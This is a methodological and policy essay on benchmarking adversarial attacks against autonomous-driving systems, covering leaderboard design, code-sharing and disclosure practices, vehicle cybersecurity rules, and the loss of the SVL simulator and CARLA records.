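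*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also criticises the test, arguing that the standard setting is unrealistically strong because even a simple detector can recognise almost all the altered images. With such a detector in place, other attacks outperform AutoAttack. This is a reasonable objection to using the scores to measure practical risk, but it matters less if the aim is to find out which classifiers withstand the worst permitted change.

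### Which of these rules would work for driving?

A driving platform could adopt independent testing and the open invitation to attackers almost unchanged, but the tests would be time-consuming. Running four standard attacks and a clean baseline, with 300 five-minute runs for each, would take 125 hours per driving stack. The platform would also have to choose the four attacks. Unlike AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning, a road patch depends on the camera, the location and the light.

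The worst-case score is harder to transfer. An altered image that fools a deterministic classifier will fool it again, so anyone can check the claim in seconds. A crash in a flaky simulator may not happen twice. Suppose ten attacks each succeed 20 percent of the time and the platform runs each one ten times. The chance that at least one appears to succeed in 40 percent of runs or more is

1 − 0.879¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

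where 0.879 is the chance that a single attack stays below 40 percent. If the platform always listed the worst result, its scores would get worse as people submitted more attacks, even if none of the new attacks was any stronger. The platform should rerun an apparently stronger attack with new seeds and use only the second set of runs for the score.

The three entry restrictions would mostly do harm. A GPS rule that overrides the steering model can block gradients, but it can also keep the car in its lane, as the Carnegie Mellon patch tests found. Some planners solve an optimisation problem at every step, and language models may choose words at random. Excluding such stacks would leave out designs that people use, and the simulator would still vary between runs. It would be better to accept these stacks and mark each score that no adaptive attack has yet tested, much as RobustBench flags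 doubtful estimates.

### A leaderboard for attackers and defenders

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, the Carnegie Mellon study, proposes a new CARLA leaderboard where some teams would submit attacks and others would submit more robust agents. The proposal is short and does not specify who would run the leaderboard, how it would calculate scores, or what attackers would be allowed to know.

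The technical basis is promising because the team loaded its patches into CARLA while the simulation was running. A contestant could therefore submit an image and a location, and the organisers could test the patch on many unmodified agents.

Access to the agents is a bigger obstacle, because the attacks needed the vision models' weights and CARLA keeps submitted code confidential. A new leaderboard could require defenders to publish their weights, but that would probably deter companies. It could also give attackers a limited number of queries and rank open and closed agents separately, because a single ranking would reward defenders for keeping their weights secret.

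The order of entries matters too. A defender who sees a patch before submitting can train an agent to ignore that pattern, while an attacker who goes last can exploit any weakness in the new defence. Fixed rounds would be fairer, with defenders submitting first and the organisers freezing their agents. Attackers would then have a set period to design adaptive attacks. In the next round, defenders could respond, and the organisers would test the new agents against both old and new attacks.

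Average scores would depend on who enters. Teams often build on earlier agents, so a leaderboard could contain nine variants of one design and only one agent of another. A patch that works only on the first design would succeed against 90 percent of agents, and one that works only on the second would succeed against 10 percent, even if both are equally effective on their targets. The organisers should publish the result for every pair of patch and agent, and count closely related agents as one group in any average.

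Testing every attack against every agent would take a long time. Ten attacks and ten agents make 100 pairs, and 300 five-minute runs of each pair would take 2,500 hours, or more than three months on one machine. A yearly contest with a few agents would be a more realistic start than an open leaderboard. The AutoDriving CTF already includes much of the attackers' half of such a contest, since its players attack systems that the organisers provide.

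### Conflicts of interest

The small number of specialists makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. ASGuard, a UC Irvine team led by Qi Alfred Chen with Junjie Shen as captain, won the 2020 AutoDriving CTF. Chen and Shen later co-wrote the PASS workshop paper with researchers from Baidu Security, which hosted the contest. The paper says that "we" organised the 2020 contest, although Chen and Shen had competed in it. The Baidu researchers probably organised it without them.

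Neither account suggests that the hosts favoured the winners, and Chen credits his group's research experience. But Chen and Shen had also co-written a 2020 paper on attacking object trackers, the component that made the 60 percent truck patch fail. An outsider can't easily judge how disadvantaged an ordinary team was. The organisers could have answered such questions by publishing the challenge software and the entries after the contest.

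CARLA's position is similar. Three of the nine open-source Leaderboard agents listed in the Carnegie Mellon study (Rails, LBC and CILRS) come from papers that share an author with the paper that introduced CARLA. CARLA's terms contain no rule about entries from people close to the organisers, though the shared authorship doesn't mean that the agents' developers knew the secret routes.

The RobustBench maintainers have two conflicts of interest, because two of them designed AutoAttack and several have their own defences on the leaderboard. As a safeguard, anyone can download most of the classifiers and repeat the standard test with one command. The ranking also shows no obvious favouritism. A 2020 defence by Andriushchenko, one of the project's leaders, is 73rd of the 76 entries in the main table on the software page.

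A platform should let its developers enter their own attacks and driving stacks, because excluding them would remove some of the best work. But it should label those entries and have another group run the tests. Anyone who has seen the secret scenarios should compete outside the ranking.

### Appeals, corrections and credit

CARLA's organisers can disqualify an entry or ban a whole team for breaking the rules or for behaviour that "could be perceived as dishonest". The terms provide no appeal process. Such broad powers are understandable when the organisers provide free computing, but a mistaken ban could damage a research group's reputation. An attack platform should give the team the evidence, allow a reply within a fixed period and have someone uninvolved in the original decision review the case. If the dispute concerns a score, the reviewer should rerun the test with new seeds and share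 the logs.

Both leaderboards have corrected errors in public, as CARLA did with the scoring formula that rewarded early stopping. In May 2022, the RobustBench maintainers found that they had been resizing and cropping images unnecessarily in a test of ordinary image damage, such as blur. The correction swapped the top two entries. A driving platform should also correct errors in public, and it should show the old score beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, because papers may already have cited the old score.

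Credit is important because checking other people's work takes time and rarely leads to a publication. A team that publishes a Leaderboard result can add a description of its method and a link to its paper, but this credit can disappear. According to the Carnegie Mellon study, the records of past agents were lost when the Leaderboard moved to EvalAI in 2025. Some results survive on CARLA's *Previous Challenges* page, including those of the 2020 contest, which had more than 45 teams.

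An attack platform should also credit by name anyone who lowers a defence's score, repeats a result or reports a well-run experiment that failed, and give each contribution a permanent reference that others can cite. Without that credit, researchers have little reason to test an attack that somebody else has already published.

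## How openly can attack code and hardware designs be shared?

A team testing another team's published attack needs the code, the hardware design or at least the finished pattern. In 2022 these were often unavailable. Shen and colleagues searched for public code for every paper in their survey and found it for seven of the 34 from security conferences (20.6 percent). Of the 12 papers on sensor attacks, only one had public code. The rate was over 50 percent for papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences.

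### Why so little code was public

Shen and colleagues doubt that security researchers are less willing to share. Half of the papers on speech recognition and speaker identification at security conferences came with code, about the same as in computer vision. The attacks in those speech and speaker papers nearly all use sound, while driving attacks at the same conferences vary much more and many need hardware. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023), which compares machine learning, robotics and control, describes a similar problem in robotics, where code written for one group's machine often can't easily run on another's.

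Hardware explains only part of the gap. Excluding the 12 sensor papers, six of the remaining 22 security papers (27 percent) had public code, still about half the computer-vision rate. Stop-sign attacks need little more than a printer, yet Wang and colleagues couldn't obtain code for any of the attacks they selected in 2023.

There seems to be no later count for driving attacks alone. Some recent papers share their work. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), for example, links to its code and data. It also reprints a rule from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that reviewers can't reject a paper for missing code unless the code is central, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. Under this rule, a paper that presents an attack can keep its code private.

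The share of papers with available code is higher in security research generally. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) gathered artifact information on 2,268 papers from four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025 and obtained code for 1,388, or 61 percent. That sample may leave out papers that never offered an artifact, so the share across all papers at those conferences could be lower.

Released code also often doesn't work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an earlier check of 744 papers on AI in security from 2013 to 2022, which took more than eight person-years. Only 298 papers had artifacts. The checkers could run 46 percent of these, and 20 percent of the code repositories they tested reproduced the published results. That is at most about 60 papers, or 8 percent of the total.

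### Hardware references and attack models

Shen and colleagues propose two ways to share attacks that need equipment. One is a hardware reference, meaning the circuit diagrams, board layouts, parts lists and experimental procedures that another group would need to rebuild a device. Their example is a LiDAR spoofing device that Shin and colleagues documented on a website.

For *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, another group rebuilt the device and raised the number of false points it could create from at most 10 to about 100. The group then added false points to road recordings from Baidu's Apollo team, trying 100 directions and 100 random patterns, but Apollo's LiDAR perception detected no phantom obstacle. The group had to develop a more targeted attack. Shin and colleagues' openness therefore led to a stronger device, but also to evidence that false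 points alone were not enough to fool a driving stack.

Part of this test didn't require the device, because the group also replayed recorded false points from Shin and colleagues' original attack. Such recordings let a team without a laser test its perception software, and they contain no instructions for building the device. However, they apply only to the sensor and conditions used for the recording.

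The other proposal is to share an attack model, which is software that reproduces an attack's effect on the sensor data. Researchers have modelled the flare that a light beam causes in a camera lens and the blur that sound causes by disturbing the camera's stabiliser. Shen and colleagues recommend sharing this code because physical experiments or earlier publications support the models, but the support is uneven. The LiDAR model came with measurements, while the GPS model allows any false position.

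A hardware reference and an attack model let a second team check different parts of the same claim. If the car never fails without the attack's effect, then

P(failure) = P(effect) · P(failure | effect)

Suppose a device produces the intended effect on 20 percent of passing cars, and a car that experiences the effect fails 90 percent of the time, so the attack works on 18 percent of passing cars. A team can check the 20 percent figure with the hardware reference and the 90 percent figure with the attack model. A team with only the model could replicate the more alarming 90 percent figure perfectly and still not know whether the attack is practical.

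Developers should therefore release the measurements behind a model along with its code. The group that rebuilt Shin and colleagues' device had to take its own measurements because earlier publications didn't include detailed measurements of what an attacker could do. Developers should also give the model's date and the exact sensor name, since better attack equipment can make the model's limits outdated.

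### Arguments for and against open release

The best argument for open release is that a paper rarely includes every setting, as Hamon and Junklewitz found when they rebuilt the GRAPHITE traffic-sign attack. People who build defences also need more than a finished patch, because testing against an adaptive attack requires them to change the attack and compute it again. Small groups benefit most from open release, because they may otherwise compare their defences only with whatever is easy to reproduce, while a large laboratory can spend months rebuilding an attack.

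The main argument for restriction is that someone could use the files to attack cars on a public road. Carmakers may need months to fix a weakness, and some cars will never get the update. If the weakness is in how a sensor works, a software update may not fix it. Suppliers also have legitimate secrets, such as how a LiDAR encodes its pulses, and may refuse to cooperate if a platform would publish them.

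Withholding code makes attacks harder to repeat, as the PASS team found with the SIB stop-sign attack. But it hinders people checking a result more than it hinders attackers, because the checkers have to reproduce a particular attack closely enough to judge the original claim, whereas an attacker can use any version that works.

The risk also depends on what the files contain. Most sign attacks failed in Wang and colleagues' tests of production cars, so publishing a patch computed for an open detector probably adds little risk for those cars. Publishing a complete design for a device that hides pedestrians from a LiDAR now on sale is riskier. It seems reasonable to release simulator plugins, attack models and most patches for open detectors immediately, and to consider restrictions mainly for working devices and for attacks tuned to a commercial product.

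Zhang and colleagues similarly share the analysis graphs, language-model prompts and proof-of-concept source code from their survey of sensor attacks, but withhold exploit code and details that would make physical sensor attacks easier.

### Arrangements between open and closed

| Arrangement | What a second team can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Access on request | Potentially everything | Anything, if the owner refuses or doesn't reply |
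| Remote evaluation without download | Whether the same test gives the same score | Errors in code that only the host can read |
| Delayed release | Everything, after the delay | The result while it is new |
| Results without attack files | The calculations, and sometimes the rest of the stack | Whether the attack really produces those results |

PASS currently grants access on request, which depends on people answering e-mails. *SoK: Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences for industrial controllers, found source code for only 19 papers, or 16 percent. The survey team e-mailed 91 authors to request the missing code. Sixteen replied, and 13 of those didn't share it. Some had finished the project long ago or said that the first author had moved to another institution. A platform that restricts access should therefore keep its own copy of each attack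 and assign access decisions to a role that will still be filled in five years, such as a committee chair.

With remote evaluation, which the PASS developers once planned to offer, an outsider submits a stack or an attack and receives a score. This protects the files, but the host's mistakes would affect everyone's results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that small differences in sensor processing, controller settings or metric thresholds can change a driving score considerably. Outsiders can't see such differences on a remote server. The host could reduce the problem by publishing its settings and logs and by letting users run their own controls, including an unaltered sign.

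The same survey lists other kinds of partial release, such as code that runs a model without the code that trains it, or model weights that work with only one version of a simulator. It recommends stating, for every method, whether the code, weights, training procedure and evaluation server are available, and what the licence is. An attack platform should do the same for the hardware design and the finished attack files, because "open source" could otherwise mean anything from a plotting script to a complete experiment.

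Publishing results without attack files is the most restrictive option, but it can still be useful. The PASS team had only average miss rates for its SIB test. A record of every frame, with the car's distance from the sign and whether the detector found the sign, would be better. Another team could then test a different tracker or planner without having the attack pattern. The distances are essential because a car that brakes earlier sees the sign from different positions at different times.

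### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, researchers first report a weakness privately to those who can fix it. The two sides agree on when to publish, usually after a fix is ready. If the company doesn't respond, many researchers publish at a fixed deadline. For ordinary software, deadlines of 45 to 120 days are common. Fixes for cars often take longer because they may involve several suppliers, new safety tests and a recall.

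*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a camera attack that the researchers disclosed to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, along with a proposed way to detect it. They chose companies whose systems resemble the one in their threat model, but tested the attack only on open-source models and datasets. The companies therefore received a plausible warning without proof that their products were vulnerable. The researchers report no reply or fix in their ethics statement.

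*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on software that maps the road as the car drives. The researchers informed the maintainers of the affected models and the relevant companies, and planned to put the details and possible countermeasures on a public website. Informing the maintainers is sensible because carmakers may build on a public model and inherit its weaknesses.

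A conventional software flaw is easier to handle. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026) examines a recall update for a car's brake computer. The researchers told the computer's manufacturer of their plans in early 2025, before starting the technical analysis, and contacted it again near the end. They also informed the road-safety authorities in the United States and Canada, and two of the three affected carmakers received the results. The paper covers only flaws that the recall had already fixed, and the researchers limited how much code they shared. Their demonstration can confirm that an attacker could run code on the brake computer, but it leaves out how to control the brakes.

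By then, about 310,000 units had the new software. The researchers conclude that publication "introduces no new risks", but this holds only for vehicles that have received the update, and recalls rarely reach every owner. Still, the researchers could name the exact software versions that no longer had the flaws.

It is rarely possible to confirm that a weakness to adversarial patches has been fixed. Retraining a detector may stop one pattern but leave the model vulnerable to another, so researchers and carmakers could disagree about the fix for years. A platform that delays releasing attack code or hardware designs should set the release date at the start and extend it only if a company gives a specific reason, such as a recall in progress. It could publish the threat model and the results immediately.

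### What the rules for carmakers require

UN Regulation No. 155, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union in January 2025, covers cybersecurity in type approval, the official process that allows a manufacturer to sell a vehicle model. Manufacturers must have processes to monitor, detect and respond to attacks and vulnerabilities, including in cars already in use. If a vulnerability needs a response, they must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't give a number of days.

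Manufacturers must also test their security measures before approval, and the authority or its technical service tests a vehicle too. At least once a year, the manufacturer reports its monitoring results, including information on new attacks, to the authority or technical service. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management system.

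The regulation doesn't call for public benchmarks or require manufacturers to publish vulnerabilities. Suppliers' know-how in an application is treated as confidential. Approval authorities use a secure database to share their assessment methods and the minimum performance they accept with each other. This is probably the closest the regulation comes to a common benchmark, but researchers can't use it to compare attacks. They also can't rely on the yearly reports to learn whether a carmaker has fixed a weakness they disclosed.

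ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, similarly covers continuing vulnerability analysis, incident response and updates until cybersecurity support ends, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. It doesn't call for public benchmarks either, and BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* notes that it prescribes no specific technology or solutions. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* observes that the industry has focused more on assessing risks during development than on handling vulnerabilities and incidents.

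The UN regulation mentions the standard in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. BSI overstates this link when it describes compliance with the standard as a requirement for the industry because the UN rules cite it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says more cautiously that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard.

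Older cars are the hardest case for a policy of waiting for a fix. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer's security processes to cover a model until no vehicles of that type remain in use. But a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, contains a request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, with Regulation 155 as one example. If a manufacturer stops supplying updates while its cars are still on the road, a platform can't protect their owners by waiting a few more months. It can leave out the details specific to those cars and release the rest.

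## How does a benchmark outlast its simulator, host and maintainers?

Shared platforms also depend on outside software that its developers can stop supporting. The PASS prototype ran on SVL Simulator, a driving simulator that the electronics company LG had already stopped developing when the PASS papers appeared in March and April 2022.

### The end of SVL

LG suspended active development of its SVL simulator on 1 January 2022. It planned no more bug fixes, stopped reviewing outside code changes, and promised to try to keep the simulator's online service running until at least 30 June. LG told an Autoware Foundation meeting that it had moved its engineers to more strategically important work, according to the minutes (Autoware Foundation, 2022). It also left the foundation, whose members were still connecting SVL to their own scenario software.

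The source code stayed public, and GitHub users had copied it more than 500 times. But the last release, 2021.3, needed an online service named WISE to download maps and vehicle models and to set up and start tests. LG didn't release the code for WISE and had no plans to transfer the project to anyone else. Someone who built the simulator from the public code would therefore have had no maps to load and no way to start a test, unless they rewrote the part that relied on WISE.

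WISE kept running for a while after the promised date, which may have encouraged people to keep relying on it. In a GitHub discussion titled *Cloud Service don't work*, one user said they had deleted their local copies of the simulator's files and couldn't download them again. Another said they were in the middle of a master's thesis.

Volunteers tried to rescue SVL by building SORA-SVL, which replaces WISE with a server that users run on their own computers, and by saving copies of maps, vehicles and plugins for users to download. They plan to add a way for users to create new test templates and sensor configurations, so the project seems better suited to repeating an old test than to designing a new one. Yuqi Huai, a graduate student at UC Irvine, was still maintaining it in mid-2025, according to the Autoware Foundation.

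The other project, OSSDC SIM, is a modified version of the simulator that runs without WISE. In a copy of its project page from August 2026, more than four years after LG's deadline, OSSDC still promised that a way to save users' files from WISE would come "soon", so at least the page looks abandoned.

Neither rescue is enough to reproduce the PASS results, because the PASS team modified SVL to add its attacks. Another group would need that modified version as well as the maps. LG's licence allows people to share modified versions for non-commercial use, so it shouldn't prevent this.

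As of November 2025, the PASS project page mentioned no move to another simulator. The only sign of one is an adversarial scenario generator that Chi Zhang, a UC Irvine graduate student, was building on PASS in 2025, using CARLA. No one seems to have published a repeat of the PASS stop-sign tests in CARLA. Like PASS, the SysAdv study used SVL, so repeating it means relying on the same unsupported simulator.

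### The Leaderboard's missing records

The CARLA Leaderboard's software survived, but the benchmark's move to EvalAI in 2025 removed the historical records of agents' performance, according to *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Carnegie Mellon study. The leaderboard was directing teams to EvalAI by February 2025, which fits the study's date. But CARLA's announcement of version 2.1 doesn't mention the records, so the claim that they are gone rests on the study.

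That team had good reason to look for the records, because it chose its targets from the best-performing agents of 2019 to 2023. Readers can now check that choice only in part. Papers With Code 2, a community site built from an archive of published results, lists driving scores of 79.95 for ReasonNet, 76.18 for InterFuser and 75.14 for TCP in its *Autonomous Vehicles on CARLA Leaderboard* table. These scores support the choice of TCP, but the table gives only the overall driving score, so readers can't tell whether an agent lost points through collisions or by failing to finish its routes.

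Some later scores survive in announcements. CARLA (2024) reported that LLM4AD won the SENSORS track of Leaderboard 2.0 with 6.9 points, 23 percent ahead of its nearest competitor, which must have scored about 5.6. The older, higher scores come from Leaderboard 1.0, and CARLA (2023) introduced new regions, new routes and more traffic scenarios with version 2.0. Someone who found only the scores might wrongly conclude that driving agents had become much worse.

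Many of the agents are still available. The Carnegie Mellon study lists nine with public code, and PCLA, the tool by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, can run Leaderboard agents in newer versions of CARLA. Researchers could run these agents again, but they couldn't reproduce the official scores on their own because the test routes are secret.

Researchers would also have to check which copy of the Leaderboard's code they used. *CARLA Leaderboard 0.9.10.1*, a version kept with the code of the TransFuser agent, has denser traffic and no penalty for running a stop sign. If they used it to test a stop-sign patch, the car could run every sign and keep a perfect score, as long as it didn't hit anything. The developers made these changes in separate files and kept the originals, so researchers can restore the official penalty.

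### Different simulators under one name

Even an actively maintained simulator can change enough to make old results hard to compare. The Carnegie Mellon team reports using CARLA 0.9.10, and MetAdv uses 0.9.15. Between those versions, CARLA (2020) changed how wheels roll and collisions work, and updated all its maps. CARLA (2021) then moved to a newer release of Unreal Engine and changed how the simulator renders images. The same update made the physics fully deterministic in synchronous mode, according to CVC's *New version of CARLA released* (2021), although researchers still found many flaky tests in 0.9.15.

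A version number in a paper may not be enough to rebuild the test. The Carnegie Mellon team inserted its patches with a function that changes object textures while the simulation runs. CARLA (2021) announced that function as new in version 0.9.13, 14 months after 0.9.10. The team may have added the function to the older version or used a newer version for some of the work, and a second team would have to ask which.

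The newest version on CARLA's release list in April 2026 was 0.9.16, released in September 2025, nine months after version 0.10.0. The two belong to separate lines of development, with 0.9.16 on Unreal Engine 4.26 and 0.10.0 on Unreal Engine 5.5. CARLA (2024) expects both lines to continue for the foreseeable future, so "the latest CARLA" is ambiguous.

Moving to CARLA 0.10.0 would make some old tests impossible to repeat. As released, that version has no Town 2, where the Carnegie Mellon tests took place. Users can't change the weather or the position of the sun, which rules out the rain and sunset settings in the PASS tests. They can change the textures of only some objects, so they may not be able to put a patch in its original place.

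Even if a test still runs in a new version of the simulator, changes in lighting can alter its result. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a patch stopped TCP only when the team had corrected it for CARLA's lighting, so a patch computed for one version may fail in another. Researchers could recompute the patch for the new version, but that would test the method rather than the original patch. A platform should report results for both the original and recomputed patches.

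An optional tool in version 0.9.16 makes this problem worse. CARLA (2025) added an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's video according to a text prompt, for example by changing the weather or buildings. This helps produce varied training data, but in an attack test the model might redraw the patch along with the rest of the street. Two teams using the same CARLA version with different prompts would be running different tests.

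Physics can matter just as much. PASS's planner assumes that the car brakes at 3.4 m/s². Suppose that after an update to the tyre model the car achieves only 3.2 m/s². From 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the extra stopping distance is

13.4² / (2 · 3.2) − 13.4² / (2 · 3.4) ≈ 1.65 metres

so a car that used to stop just before the line would cross it, unless the controller corrected the error in time. The violation would have nothing to do with the patch. Version 0.10.0 has a new physics engine, and the roads in its only town now have potholes and speed bumps.

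Timing can change too. CARLA 0.9.16 and 0.10.0 can both connect to stacks that use ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, without a separate bridge. The CARLA team says this reduces delays, so a stack may receive its camera images sooner than it did in the original test.

### When only the scoring changes

A new scoring formula can reverse a ranking even if every car drives exactly as before. Penalties compound under both CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, with a factor of 0.7 for each red light, but version 2.0 has more types of infraction. In version 2.1, the penalty factor is

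P = 1 / (1 + Σ c · n)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the weight for that type, 0.4 for a red light. One red light costs almost the same under both formulas, but the difference grows with the number of infractions:

| Agent | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the route and runs ten red lights | 2.8 | 20.0 |
| Stops after 30% of the route, having run three red lights | 10.3 | 13.6 |

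The agent that stops early loses under the new formula, whereas it won under the old one. If infractions occur at a steady rate, driving farther now always raises the score. An agent that completes a fraction x of the route, at a rate of N infractions per full route, scores 100x / (1 + cNx), where c is the penalty weight per infraction. This score increases with x.

The formula also affects how harmful an attack looks. If a patch makes the first agent run one stop sign as well, the same error lowers its score by 20 percent in version 2.0 but by only 5 percent in version 2.1.

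Scoring changes are the easiest changes to repair if someone has kept the logs. CARLA Leaderboard gives each team a results file listing the infractions and the distance completed on each route, so anyone with the file can recalculate most scores without running the simulator. But the recalculated score is still for an agent tuned to the old rules. A team that tuned its agent to stop early might have tuned it to keep driving if the new rules had applied.

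The file also needs a version number. CARLA's example record has no field for one, and readers can't infer the version from its penalty factor. The record gives a factor of 0.8 for running one red light, but the correct value is 0.7 in versions 1.0 and 2.0 and about 0.71 in version 2.1. CARLA uses the same example for all three versions, so the 0.8 is probably left over from an earlier set of rules.

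### What would have prevented the losses

Only two preservation measures, funding and a named successor, could have helped with both losses.

| Measure | Could it have kept SVL usable? | Could it have saved the Leaderboard's records? |
|---|---|---|
| Archived assets and model weights | Partly; users would still need a replacement for WISE | No |
| Containers | Only if they included a replacement for WISE | No |
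| Raw logs in a separate archive | No, but others could still check the old results | Yes |
| Numbered benchmark versions | No | No, but they make the surviving scores easier to interpret |
| Re-running reference attacks | No, but it would show how results change in a new simulator | No |
| Funding | Only if LG had agreed to continue or hand over WISE | Probably, if it covered copying the records |
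| Named successor | Yes, if LG had also handed over WISE | Probably, if the successor had to keep the records |

A platform should archive the source code, the compiled simulator with its maps and vehicles, the agents' weights and the exact patch files. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, holds a copy of CARLA's change history, which helps researchers find out what differed between versions. But as SVL's users learned, code is of little use without the maps and vehicles. Old versions of CARLA from 0.9.12 onward can also be hard to rebuild from source because they need CARLA's own modified copy of Unreal Engine.

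A container still relies on the graphics driver of the computer it runs on, so one from 2020 may not work with a graphics card from 2030. It may also depend on online services, so maintainers should start each archived container with the network disconnected. That test would have revealed SVL's dependence on WISE immediately, and it would catch newer dependencies, such as the optional online traffic service that the company Inverted AI provides for CARLA users.

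Raw logs are cheap to store, but publishing them can reveal secret test routes. The Leaderboard's results files include the coordinates of each infraction, and CARLA used the same test routes for versions 2.0 and 2.1. The organisers could deposit the full logs in an independent archive, publish a copy without coordinates, and release the coordinates when they retire the routes.

Each benchmark version should have one number covering the simulator, maps, scenarios and scoring, since a change to any of them can alter the result. When maintainers rerun older attacks on a new version, they should include some close to the point of failure, because these would reveal much more than attacks that work at every speed. For example, with two of the PASS stack variants, ShapeShifter worked every time at 10 mph and never at 15 mph, so rerunning both tests could reveal a fairly small change in braking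 or rendering.

These comparisons have to happen while the old version still runs. LG gave its users almost six months. Testing one PASS stack variant in all 45 settings took 450 runs. At a minute per run, that is about seven and a half hours, so computing time would not have been the main obstacle to repeating the tests in CARLA. Adapting the attacks and the driving stack would have taken much longer, which is a good reason to choose a second simulator before the first is at risk of being discontinued.

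LG said it stopped work on SVL because its priorities had changed, so more money might not have saved the simulator. Funding matters more for the Leaderboard, where sponsors pay for the free test runs. CARLA cancelled its 2025 challenge because of unspecified circumstances and encouraged people to run the Leaderboard on their own computers. A platform should reserve some money for closing down, including a final export of the records and a few months of running the old and new hosts in parallel.

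The successor should be an organisation with written permission to take over the code, the files and the web address. CADRI, the shared cloud service that UC Irvine researchers are planning, will need such an arrangement because its users could become as dependent on it as SVL's users were on WISE. In 2025, Yuqi Huai, the graduate student who was keeping SVL running, was also responsible for developing CADRI.
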